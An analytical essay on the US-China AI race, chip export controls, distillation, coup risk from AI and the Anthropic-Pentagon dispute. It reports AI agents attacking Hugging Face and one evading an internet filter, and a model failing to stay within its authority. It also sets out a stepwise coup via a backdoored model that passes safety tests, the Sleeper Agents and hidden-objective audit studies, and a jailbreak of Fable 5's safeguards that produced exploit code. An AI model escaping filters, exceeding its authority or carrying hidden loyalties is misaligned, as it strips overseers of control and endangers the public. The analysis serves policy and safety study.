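| 3 December | HeadTopics, on Raschka | The same two models, on an older fixed index | 368 against 337 |

In the last two rows, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 28% below Claude Fable 5.2 on one index and 8% below it on the other, so gaps in per cent are unreliable. Headlines about China's progress often rest on such figures. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimate of 6% for June, down from 9% in May. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published in October by the state-run China Daily, gave around 3%. These figures don't show how long China would take to catch up. *How far behind are open models* also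 compared public tests with private ones, which developers can't train for, and found that the public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost half.

Most of this evidence fits a backward-looking gap of four to seven months, though it is less certain whether the gap was growing at the end of 2026. No single Western lab leads its American competitors by that much. By Epoch's count, the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, about once every seven weeks.

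### Chips, rented computers and copied answers

Based on computing power alone, China should be further behind the United States in AI. 80,000 Hours reports that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China and produces about 50 times as much. Researchers estimate that such a shortage should put China about 13 months behind, twice the gap they measure.

China gets more compute than the export controls seem to allow. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American agency that runs the controls, barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China. As National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains, the rule didn't specify whether a company in Malaysia could keep the chips and rent time on them to a Chinese customer. Data centres soon multiplied in Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand.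 In 2025, according to 80,000 Hours, four engineers flew from Beijing to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives, planning to train a model on about 300 rented servers and fly home with it. Other chips go to China illegally. Anthropic cites a case where American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion.

American policy has changed direction. In January 2026, BIS stopped presuming that it would deny applications to export chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China and began to review them case by case, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* describes. Exporters had to meet conditions, including an independent laboratory test for every shipment. Beijing told its AI companies to hold off buying, to protect its own chip industry. They instead bought more than a million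 of Nvidia's gaming and design cards, which fall just under the export limits.

Then in November Washington went after the rentals. BIS (2026) announced that it wanted to stop Chinese firms from getting round the controls through data centres in third countries. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) sets out the terms:

- Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, needs a licence if they know that it gives a Chinese-owned company more than a set amount of computing power.
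- Exporters also need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless an American company will use them.
- Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips. China had the equivalent of 231,000 H100s in October 2025, according to the Oxford Martin memo on multinational development, so the rule covers quite small projects. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule prohibited these rentals all along. The new rule also repeals an unenforced Biden-era control on exporting model weights, so it tightens policy on compute while loosening it on finished models.

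Distillation explains much of the remaining difference between the expected gap and the measured one. The Institute for Progress, cited by 80,000 Hours, estimates that distillation closes about half the gap between American and Chinese models, as much as quadrupling China's chip supply would. The think tank CNAS (2026) adds that American data centres generate the training material, and that once one Chinese company has learned from an American model, others can freely learn from that company's model.

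Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether a developer with a tenth of its competitors' compute could make up the difference. Inventing better methods also takes compute, and competitors can copy published ideas too. Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is the most promising route because it helps the side that is behind. But a small model can't absorb everything. DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions, while a distilled version with 32 billion parameters scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored only 33.8%. Reasoning models also need large-scale trial-and-error training, which distillation can't fully replace. Epoch tentatively concludes that distillation shrinks a tenfold disadvantage severalfold but doesn't remove it.

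Chinese researchers also deserve credit for their own work. Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April 2026 that distillation can improve a model only up to a point, and that American researchers recognise genuine inventions in what Chinese labs publish.

Defences against distillation seem to be slowing Chinese developers down. In September, Anthropic attributed nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its models to developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report that relies on unnamed sources, says Z.AI has missed its November target for GLM-5.5 partly because of these defences. Moonshot, which denied in July that distillation explained the performance of its Kimi K3 model, has begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's have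 become harder to use. One company's defences therefore do little unless its competitors have them too.

### Have the controls worked?

Controls have an effect where governments enforce them. After Washington threatened to restrict shipments to Malaysia, Malaysia began requiring export permits, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80%, according to 80,000 Hours. People in the Chinese industry also complain of a chip shortage. Epoch quotes Zhipu's Tang Jie saying that the gap with America may be widening, and Anthropic quotes an executive at a Chinese cloud company who called the effect of getting American chips "huge, really huge". These people would benefit from looser controls, so they may exaggerate, but their complaints are still some evidence that the shortage is hurting them.

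Washington tightened its chip export controls several times after 2023, and the gap with China stayed roughly the same. Epoch guesses that the difference in compute didn't change much either, since Chinese companies kept finding chips. That is evidence that the controls leaked, but they may still have had some effect, because China might have caught up without them.

Critics also argue that controls push China to build a chip industry that nobody can later cut off. DeepSeek is moving its software to Huawei's chips, and Beijing's advice against buying Nvidia's H200 fits the same policy. Anthropic replies that Beijing began investing heavily in chips years before the controls. China's chips are also still far behind. By Tom's Hardware's figures, one of Nvidia's new Rubin chips can do about 25 times as much computing as Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT when running a model. But a controlled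 market could still help Huawei in the 2030s, so controls that work over three years may work less well over ten.

The November rule will be a better test than anything so far, but it can't be judged yet because suppliers have until mid-February 2027 to get licences. Z.AI's missed target is therefore better evidence about defences against distillation than about the rule. Moonshot rents most of its training compute and prefers overseas suppliers. If it loses those suppliers entirely, Reuters's source expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more, with Kimi K4 slipping to around the middle of 2027. Moonshot is already looking for data centres in Europe. DeepSeek should suffer less because it is turning to Huawei. If Moonshot falls behind DeepSeek while both face the same defences against distillation, the rule will probably be the reason.

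### A model of the race

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modeled mathematically the idea that a longer lead allows more caution in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016).

In this model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability, set at random between zero and a maximum, μ. Each then chooses a safety level, *s*, from 0 to 1, which is the probability of avoiding disaster if that team wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. With an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the result is safe, and with an enmity of 1, it considers another team's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

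Armstrong and his colleagues look for the equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own. If every team knows every team's capability and the leader is ahead by Δ, the leader chooses a safety level of *s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At full enmity (*e* = 1), its safety level equals its lead, so a lead of 0.3 gives a 30% chance of avoiding disaster. Halving the enmity doubles that to 60%, because a rival that minds the leader's victory less has less reason to cut its own precautions to overtake.

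More teams usually make the race more dangerous. If no team knows any capability, even its own, each chooses *s* = μ/(*ne*), where *n* is the number of teams. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Knowing capabilities also increases the danger. If two such teams can see each other's capabilities, a team in a close race knows that it can take only a little caution without losing its lead. The average lead is a third, so the average chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%.

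That is awkward for anyone who publishes rankings of AI systems. But the model covers only knowledge of capabilities. It doesn't include an inspector who could assure each team that the others were keeping their precautions, which is the role Amodei wants outside evaluators to play. It also assumes a single winner and a fixed lead.

The last assumption matters most for policy. Suppose a leader is 12 months from finishing and its rival is 18. The leader can spend three months on safety and still finish three months ahead. But suppose the rival becomes alarmed, pools its country's chips, drops some of its own tests, and now needs only 14 months, which cuts the lead to two. If the leader does all three months of safety work, it finishes a month behind the rival, so it has to leave at least a third of that work undone or accept second place. Effective controls could outweigh such a reaction.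 If they first delayed the rival from 18 months to 24, and its reaction then recovered four of those months, the leader would still be eight months ahead.

A longer lead makes a race safer only if gaining it doesn't increase enmity too much. For example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 give a safety level of *s* = 0.5. If a policy raises the lead to 0.3 but doubles the enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.375. These numbers are only illustrations, and nobody has measured enmity between Washington and Beijing on such a scale.

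### When precautions look like threats

In 1950 John Herz called this problem the "security dilemma". A state arms itself to feel safe, its neighbours feel less safe and arm in turn, and everyone may end up worse off although nobody wanted a fight. Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and when outsiders can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI may meet both conditions. The same data centre can be used to serve hospitals or to plan a cyberattack, and those who want a Western lead fear that whoever leads could become unbeatable, which would give a Chinese official who believed them good reason to fear an American lead.

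It is hard to tell how strongly Beijing is reacting to American policy. Epoch sees signs in China's latest five-year plan that the country may be turning towards AGI, which the AI+ Initiative had left out. That might be a response to American policy or to what AI can now do. China's push for its own chips began before the export controls, so American pressure can't explain all of it. But Beijing's refusal of the H200 shows that it is now willing to give up good chips for independence.

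In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman accept two assumptions that might persuade the United States to race to build superintelligence: that it would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally. They infer from these that a race would be extremely dangerous. A state about to lose the race might start a war, and racing developers might lose control of what they built. A government that won would hold so much power that its own people could no longer check it, which would defeat the purpose of a democratic victory.

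Katzke and Futerman therefore compare the situation to a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each would rather hold back if it could count on the other to do the same. Suppose a government values joint restraint at 4, racing alone at 3, both sides racing at 2, and holding back alone at 1. It should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do so. On this account, inspections and reliable promises would improve safety more than another few months of lead.

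Much depends on how governments rank those outcomes. A government that thinks it can control superintelligence will prefer racing alone to joint restraint, which brings back the prisoner's dilemma. Restraint also has little appeal if a secret project could win before inspectors found it. Katzke and Futerman's argument applies less easily to chip controls than to a crash programme, because controls can slow the rival without speeding up the leader, and a large compute gap would make a secret Chinese project less likely to succeed. But a lead gained by denying China chips still looks threatening to Beijing, especially if American labs use it to go faster.

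### What the laboratories did in 2026

If a bigger lead permits caution, we would expect labs to slow down when they are ahead and press on when the race is close. Anthropic wrote that expectation into its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it had previously promised to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported. A reasonable argument for the change is that a careful developer that stops alone may let a careless one take the lead. But the top place changes hands every seven weeks, so a lab that follows such a rule may almost never be far enough ahead to pause.

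Five months later, both OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their work anyway. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI suspended part of its reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error, for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it reported that it had also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. On 20 September, an OpenAI agent got past a filter meant to keep it off the internet. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards, according to the Press Trust of India. It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authority in internal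 tests.

OpenAI had no comfortable lead when it paused. Kimi K3 had just come out, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days after the incident. Despite any fear of rivals, the labs paused because their models had broken into other people's systems, which exposed them to investigators and angry customers as well as technical danger.

Pauses of a few weeks are still a limited test. A two-week pause uses up only a small part of a four-month gap with China, so advocates of a lead can say that the gap made the pause possible. OpenAI accepted the risk of losing ground to Anthropic and Google, but it only had to be sure that they wouldn't pull away within weeks. No lab has yet paused for six months, the amount of time for safety work that Amodei had in mind when he spoke of using up part of a two-year lead.

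A longer lead also does not seem to produce caution by itself. By late November, Chinese developers were falling behind schedule and Anthropic's best public model was 18 points ahead of the best Chinese one on the Intelligence Index, yet Amodei still rejected a pause. Qian writes in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none of them had a clear answer. She argues that when China trails on models, people point to its other strengths. They cite its electricity, although China lacks the chips to use it, or its returning scientists, although 87 of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

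She explains that how large a lead feels safe depends more on fear than on test scores. A government could guard against that by stating in advance how many months of lead, on which measure, would be enough for it to slow down. Without such a figure, Washington can always treat a longer lead as a reason to seek a still longer one, and the labs never get the time for safety work that the lead was supposed to provide.

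## Whether a leader would stay accountable at home

The case for a Western lead assumes that democracies correct their own abuses of power. They would have to keep doing so for years after winning the lead, while their governments held tools that no earlier government had. Amodei doesn't take this for granted, since he lists both democracies and AI companies among the dangers. The United States matters most, because every frontier model so far has been American.

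### How strong American checks are now

V-Dem, a research institute at the University of Gothenburg, sorts countries into closed autocracies, electoral autocracies, electoral democracies and liberal democracies. In its 2026 report, which covers 2025, it moved the United States from liberal to electoral democracy for the first time in more than 50 years. The American score on its liberal democracy index fell by 24% in one year. V-Dem classes China as a closed autocracy, so the gap between the two countries is still very wide.

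V-Dem defines an electoral democracy as a country that holds free and fair multiparty elections and scores above 0.5 out of 1 on an electoral index. A liberal democracy must also give its citizens secure access to justice and score above 0.8 on an index of personal liberty, equality before the law, and judicial and legislative limits on the executive. V-Dem therefore finds that Americans can still vote their government out, but that it is less restrained between elections.

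The scores come from several thousand experts, mostly academics. V-Dem usually asks at least five of them each question about a country, such as whether the government obeys court rulings it dislikes. A statistical model adjusts for experts who mark more harshly than others. In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng suspected that experts had grown more pessimistic as news coverage of democratic decline increased. They looked at facts that need little judgement, such as how often governments lose elections and whether leaders respect term limits, and found little sign of a global decline over the previous decade. V-Dem's researchers replied that they had looked for growing pessimism among their experts and found little evidence of it.

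The criticism is a reason to be careful with one year's drop in a country whose politics the experts follow closely. But if a government punished its critics without interfering in elections, which is the kind of abuse that matters most here, it wouldn't show up in the facts Little and Meng prefer. V-Dem's figures also predate the administration's clash with Anthropic in 2026, so they don't depend on anyone's view of that dispute.

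### How AI could make a coup easier

Seizing a government by force normally requires thousands of people to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow detained the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, and sent tanks into the city. The elite Alpha unit refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this obstacle, even in an established democracy. They describe three dangers:

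- A head of government could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey him alone.
- The head of an AI project could build systems that appear to serve everyone but are secretly loyal to him.
- A few people in a lab or a government could keep the best models to themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking, persuasion and strategy that nobody else could match.

Amodei and Aschenbrenner had dictators mainly in mind when they wrote about replacing people who might refuse orders. Davidson and his colleagues apply the same reasoning to presidents and chief executives. A coup through hidden loyalties might go like this:

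1. A lab automates most of its research. Its chief executive, perhaps with one or two engineers, takes a model that lacks the usual safety training and asks it to design a loyalty that the next model will conceal.
2. AI systems prepare the training data and run the training. Few people read this work closely, so few could notice the tampering or object to it.
3. The new model passes its safety tests because it behaves normally until certain conditions arise. It then helps to train its successors and passes the loyalty on to them.
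4. The armed forces buy the model and use it in drones, communications and cyber defence.
5. Once the military depends on these systems, the chief executive gives the signal. The drones follow his orders, and the communications systems keep loyal officers from organising a response.

He never has to win over an army. Davidson and his colleagues propose safeguards against almost every step. Labs would log how their own staff use the most powerful models and require several people to approve sensitive work. They would train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally. Outsiders would audit models for hidden loyalties, and tight security would stop insiders from tampering with them afterwards. Labs would also share their strongest capabilities with several independent parties, so that nobody had exclusive access.

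Governments would require military AI to follow the law rather than one person's orders, and would buy critical systems from several suppliers. If three companies each supplied a third of the drones and one company's model had a hidden loyalty, the other two-thirds of the drones could still resist.

The audits matter most, and experiments suggest they are difficult but possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave four teams a model trained to pursue a concealed goal. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could use the model but couldn't see its weights or training data, did not. The teams knew they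 were looking for something, and someone who really wanted to conceal a goal would hide it better. Even so, the result is a good reason to give auditors the deep access that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had fully granted by the autumn of 2026.

These scenarios require AI that is much better than today's and that obeys whoever secretly controls it. In July 2026, OpenAI couldn't keep its agents from attacking Hugging Face. A plotter would have to trust systems like these with an army, and he could lose power to them. That risk might deter a sensible plotter, but if a reckless one went ahead, the public could end up with a dictator or with AI that nobody controlled.

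The danger of a coup comes from having few people who control frontier AI and few who can see how it is used. A long American lead over China doesn't by itself give anyone the means for a coup, but some ways of protecting that lead from Chinese spies, such as military secrecy, would shrink both groups.

### One project or several

Merging the leading American labs would be the extreme case of that trade-off. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Hadshar and Davidson, examines how a merger would affect racing, security and the concentration of power. They updated it in March 2025 and describe it as a rough research note.

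A single project would have no Western competitor to race against. Hadshar and Davidson expect the benefit to be smaller than it sounds, because teams inside the project might still compete and regulation could restrain racing between separate companies. Competition also helps safety, because rival companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research partly to seem more responsible.

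The effect on the race with China is less clear. Pooling American chips could lengthen the lead, which would leave more time for caution. But China could pool its chips too. If three equal labs merged in each country, each merged project would have three times the computing power of one lab, and the ratio between the two sides would not change. Bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might also slow the American project, and Beijing might try to delay it, for instance by blockading Taiwan. A government that had merged its labs to beat China would also find it politically hard to stop when it mattered, however far ahead it was.

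A merged project would have fewer systems to defend and better security help from the government, but it would also be a more valuable target. Hadshar and Davidson therefore think merging would do more to keep model weights from terrorists and criminals than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would try harder. They also see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies, though they say they aren't experts on this.

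They are more confident that a merger would concentrate power. It would leave fewer outsiders with the expertise to expose wrongdoing and remove the commercial pressure to sell advanced AI widely and cheaply. The government and the project would also grow closer, because a president can pay more attention to one project than to each of five. These changes would make it easier to install a hidden loyalty and keep access exclusive.

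Hadshar and Davidson conclude that a merger would probably do more harm than good, but that no one should be confident about the answer. They say they could be wrong if only a single project can be properly secured, if governments fail to regulate competing labs, or if China is too short of chips to respond to an American merger. They also put the chance of catastrophe from AI that escapes human control below 10%, lower than many researchers do. Someone who thinks the chance is much higher has more reason to accept concentrated power in exchange for less racing.

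The best reply to them is a single project with limits built in. It would do only the initial training and safety testing, then hand models close to the frontier to several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Its charter could forbid it to lobby, buy media companies or make money in other ways. This would preserve much of the benefit of competition for ordinary users. But Forethought points out that nothing obvious would make the project keep to its charter once it was more powerful than the people enforcing it. If it wanted to withhold a good product, it would have no rivals to take its customers, and would only have to persuade the politicians overseeing it to change a rule.

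Hadshar and Davidson dispute the claim that training costs will force a merger. They argue that if a frontier model earns more than twice what it costs to train, two companies can split the revenue and both profit. They also propose stopping any one company from pulling too far ahead, for example by making it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one.

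Their worry about regulation looks better founded after 2026, since the American labs are still racing and the main national agreement among them is voluntary. But one lab also refused a government demand that year and survived, which is an argument for keeping the labs separate.

### Anthropic against the Pentagon

Anthropic was a willing military supplier. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the company was the first frontier company to put its models on the government's classified networks. ("Department of War" is the administration's secondary name for the Department of Defense.) *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a briefing for Congress by Harris and Cho, reports that Anthropic was one of four companies to sign Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each in July 2025.

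According to Anthropic, the Pentagon insisted from September 2025 that the company's model, Claude, be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that the company agreed to drop every restriction except its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal weapons that operate with no human in the decision. Amodei regarded mass surveillance as incompatible with democratic values, but his objection to fully autonomous weapons was that current models weren't reliable enough.

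The Pentagon replied that it wanted neither. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal, WFMD reports. Officials nevertheless threatened to use a Cold War-era law to force Anthropic to comply, according to DW. They also threatened to declare the company a security risk, though it is hard to see why they would insist on having a product that was too dangerous to use.

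On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a "supply chain risk" and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Read literally, Hegseth's ban covered Amazon and Google, which sell cloud services to the Pentagon and supply Anthropic with computing power. The ban therefore threatened Anthropic far more than the loss of a $200 million contract, which was small compared with the company's annualized revenue of more than $47 billion by May.

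Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had used two laws with different definitions of a risk.

| | Federal district court, San Francisco | Federal appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law the Pentagon used | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who counts as a risk | An adversary who may sabotage or maliciously subvert a system | Any person who could deny, disrupt or manipulate how a system works |
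| First ruling | 26 March: blocked the designation and Trump's order for the time being | 8 April: left the designation in force |
| Final ruling | 27 August: the designation was unlawful | 25 September: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Result | Other agencies can use Claude, and so can contractors in work unrelated to the Pentagon | The Pentagon can remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work |

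U.S. District Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) calls the official record behind the government's measures "slim". Lin concluded that officials had wanted to make an example of the company for criticising them, and had no real reason to believe it would sabotage its own model.

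ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the Washington judges had "no quarrel" with that conclusion, because the law before them didn't require a bad motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would design Claude to refuse tasks the military considered authorised. This fear had some basis, since Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material about violence, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), an opinion piece that favours the government's reading. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor's "honest and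 upfront" enforcement of its restrictions isn't the kind of risk the law covers.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the administration opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

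Meanwhile, the rest of the government has resumed buying from Anthropic. Business Today's *Despite Pentagon blacklist, Anthropic expands US government AI deal* describes a 27 October agreement that offers Claude to federal, state and local bodies at a 40% discount. Anthropic puts its losses from the Pentagon's exclusion in the billions, but it raised $81.3 billion in its stock-market debut in November, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*.

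### A defence of civil liberties, or a company overruling voters

In the view of Anthropic's supporters, the company refused to help the government watch its own citizens, and the government punished it for saying so. Parnell replied that mass surveillance is already illegal, but as Amodei pointed out in his February statement, the government can lawfully buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Until recently these records were too scattered for officials to do much with them. AI can combine them into a profile of almost anyone, so "all lawful uses" could include what most people would call mass surveillance.

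The administration's supporters see an unelected chief executive trying to set military policy. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that authority over the military belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", MeriTalk reports. This is a serious liberal argument, because voters can remove a president and Congress can change the law, but neither can dismiss Amodei for refusing a contract. If every supplier of software, satellites and engines added its own conditions, a commander would need to check many sets of licence terms before acting. A government whose military depends on a supplier's goodwill is also close to being dominated in Pettit's sense.

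The argument justifies the Pentagon buying from another supplier. Anthropic never claimed a right to the contract, and the military had many others to choose from. But it doesn't justify telling other companies to stop trading with Anthropic, or telling civilian agencies that had no part in the dispute to stop using Claude. Lin struck down the order to contractors, and her March injunction lifted the ban on civilian agencies using Claude. Even the narrower exclusion looks excessive. Notice & Comment observes that the Pentagon could have ended the relationship through ordinary procurement but used a rarely invoked security law instead.

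Both sides were arguing about a decision that belongs to Congress. It could pass laws on whether officials may use AI to analyse data they have bought, and whether a machine may kill without a person's approval. Those laws would bind every supplier and every future president, so a company's refusal would matter much less. Until Congress acts, the decision is left to either the Pentagon, which is accountable to voters, or a company, which is not.

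The Washington ruling also complicates the safeguards against coups. A plotter's hidden loyalty and Anthropic's published restrictions both depend on a developer's power to decide what the military's AI will refuse. Henderson treated openness as the difference between them, but the majority held that Anthropic's actions count regardless of its reasons. On that reading, a company that trained its model to refuse orders to help overthrow the constitution could also be a supply chain risk if officials insisted that the orders were lawful. Davidson and his colleagues want models to have such limits. If the ruling stands, Congress or the Pentagon would have to require them, because a supplier that added them on its own could lose its military business.

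### The checks that remain

Competition between labs protects against exclusive access, at least while the lead changes every few weeks. It did much less to limit the state, because a limit set by one company applies only to that company's model. Harris and Cho report that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from eight other technology companies, including Google and xAI, in its classified systems. Altman said that OpenAI's own agreement reflected the same two principles that Anthropic had insisted on, but users still deleted ChatGPT in protest, and Claude became the most popular free app in Apple's American store. Customers rewarded Anthropic for refusing, but that did not stop the Pentagon from getting AI from other companies.

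Anthropic could also afford to refuse, because the Pentagon contract was worth less than half a per cent of its annual revenue in May. A start-up that depended on military sales might have given in, and nobody outside would have heard about it.

Courts provided the strongest check in the dispute. Lin blocked the broadest measures within a month of Trump's order, and the government obeyed. The General Services Administration, which manages federal purchasing, put Anthropic back on its lists. The Washington judges were more deferential. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reports that in April they weighed financial harm to "a single private company" against interference with military purchasing during a war, and sided with the Pentagon. The exclusion stayed in force for more than six months before they ruled on whether it was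 legal. That delay is tolerable in a contract dispute but would be far too long in the last stage of a coup. Courts also need officials to carry out their rulings, and an executive that had replaced those officials with obedient AI would have less reason to comply.

State audit laws such as Illinois's SB 315 give outsiders a legal basis for examining frontier companies, and the president doesn't control the officials who enforce them. A good auditor might catch a hidden loyalty before a model reached the military. But state laws can do little about how the federal government uses a model afterwards. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, expressly excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. State laws are also vulnerable because in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

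The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is weaker. Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit. If the companies follow it, their auditors and boards may stop a chief executive from misusing a model. But these measures apply only to the companies, and Trump said he would choose the person who oversees the accord. The accord therefore increases the White House's influence over the labs but adds no check on the White House itself.

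Employees may be a better check than any of these documents, because a lab can't yet build a frontier model without them. When OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. They had overruled the board that was supposed to hold him to account, which shows that employees don't always strengthen formal controls, but also that he needed their support more than the board's. The 1,324 people who signed the pacing letter in July 2026 had the same kind of leverage, and California's law protects employees who report catastrophic dangers. This check depends on labs needing a large human staff. As labs automate their research, fewer people will see how a model was made, and a chief executive will find it easier to do without those who object.

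## Whether a Western lead is shared by the West

Only Americans can vote out a US president who abuses AI, although a "Western lead" is supposed to belong to Britons, Canadians and Poles too. The phrase may mean that Western countries control the best models together, or only that US allies can use American models for as long as the US government allows it, which it did not for 18 days in June 2026.

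### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for general use and refused many requests related to hacking. Mythos 5 refused fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted organisations for cyber defence.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, including Americans.

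The department acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Their prompts got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic replied that weaker models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tried, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration. If so, the order stopped a British bank from using Fable 5 but didn't keep the reported ability from anyone. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the gap in its safeguards. It says the government's own testers agreed that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but that doesn't settle whether officials were right to worry about this gap.

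Officials may also have feared that a group linked to China would use the flaw to reach Mythos, according to anonymous sources in The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. That would explain the hurry, but nationality is a crude way to screen users, because an American criminal can use the same flaw and a foreign spy can open an account under an American name.

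The order was the first known American export control on a particular frontier model, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). It applied to foreigners inside the United States through the "deemed export" rule, which treats giving them controlled technology as exporting it to their home countries. Anthropic's account cites no statute. The department's usual authority is the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and its regulations let it impose a licence requirement on one company by letter, without publishing a rule first. It is less clear that this authority covers people who only query a model on someone else's servers, because the department advised in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not in itself an export. Anthropic argued its case in meetings with officials, which left the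 legal question open.

Businesses had to consider automated tools as well as staff who logged in to Claude. Many companies have a sales tool or coding agent that sends requests to a model automatically, and Greenberg Traurig warned that a foreign employee's or contractor's use of such a tool could count as an export. A German carmaker, or an American one with German engineers, would have had to find every program that called Fable 5. Most companies could fall back on Claude Opus 4.8, which the order didn't cover. Organisations that had been defending their networks with Mythos 5 had no equal substitute, if Anthropic is right that no other model was as good at finding flaws.

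American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the government let a group of them use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. When the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with officials on Mythos 5 access for its other American partners and its foreign partners.

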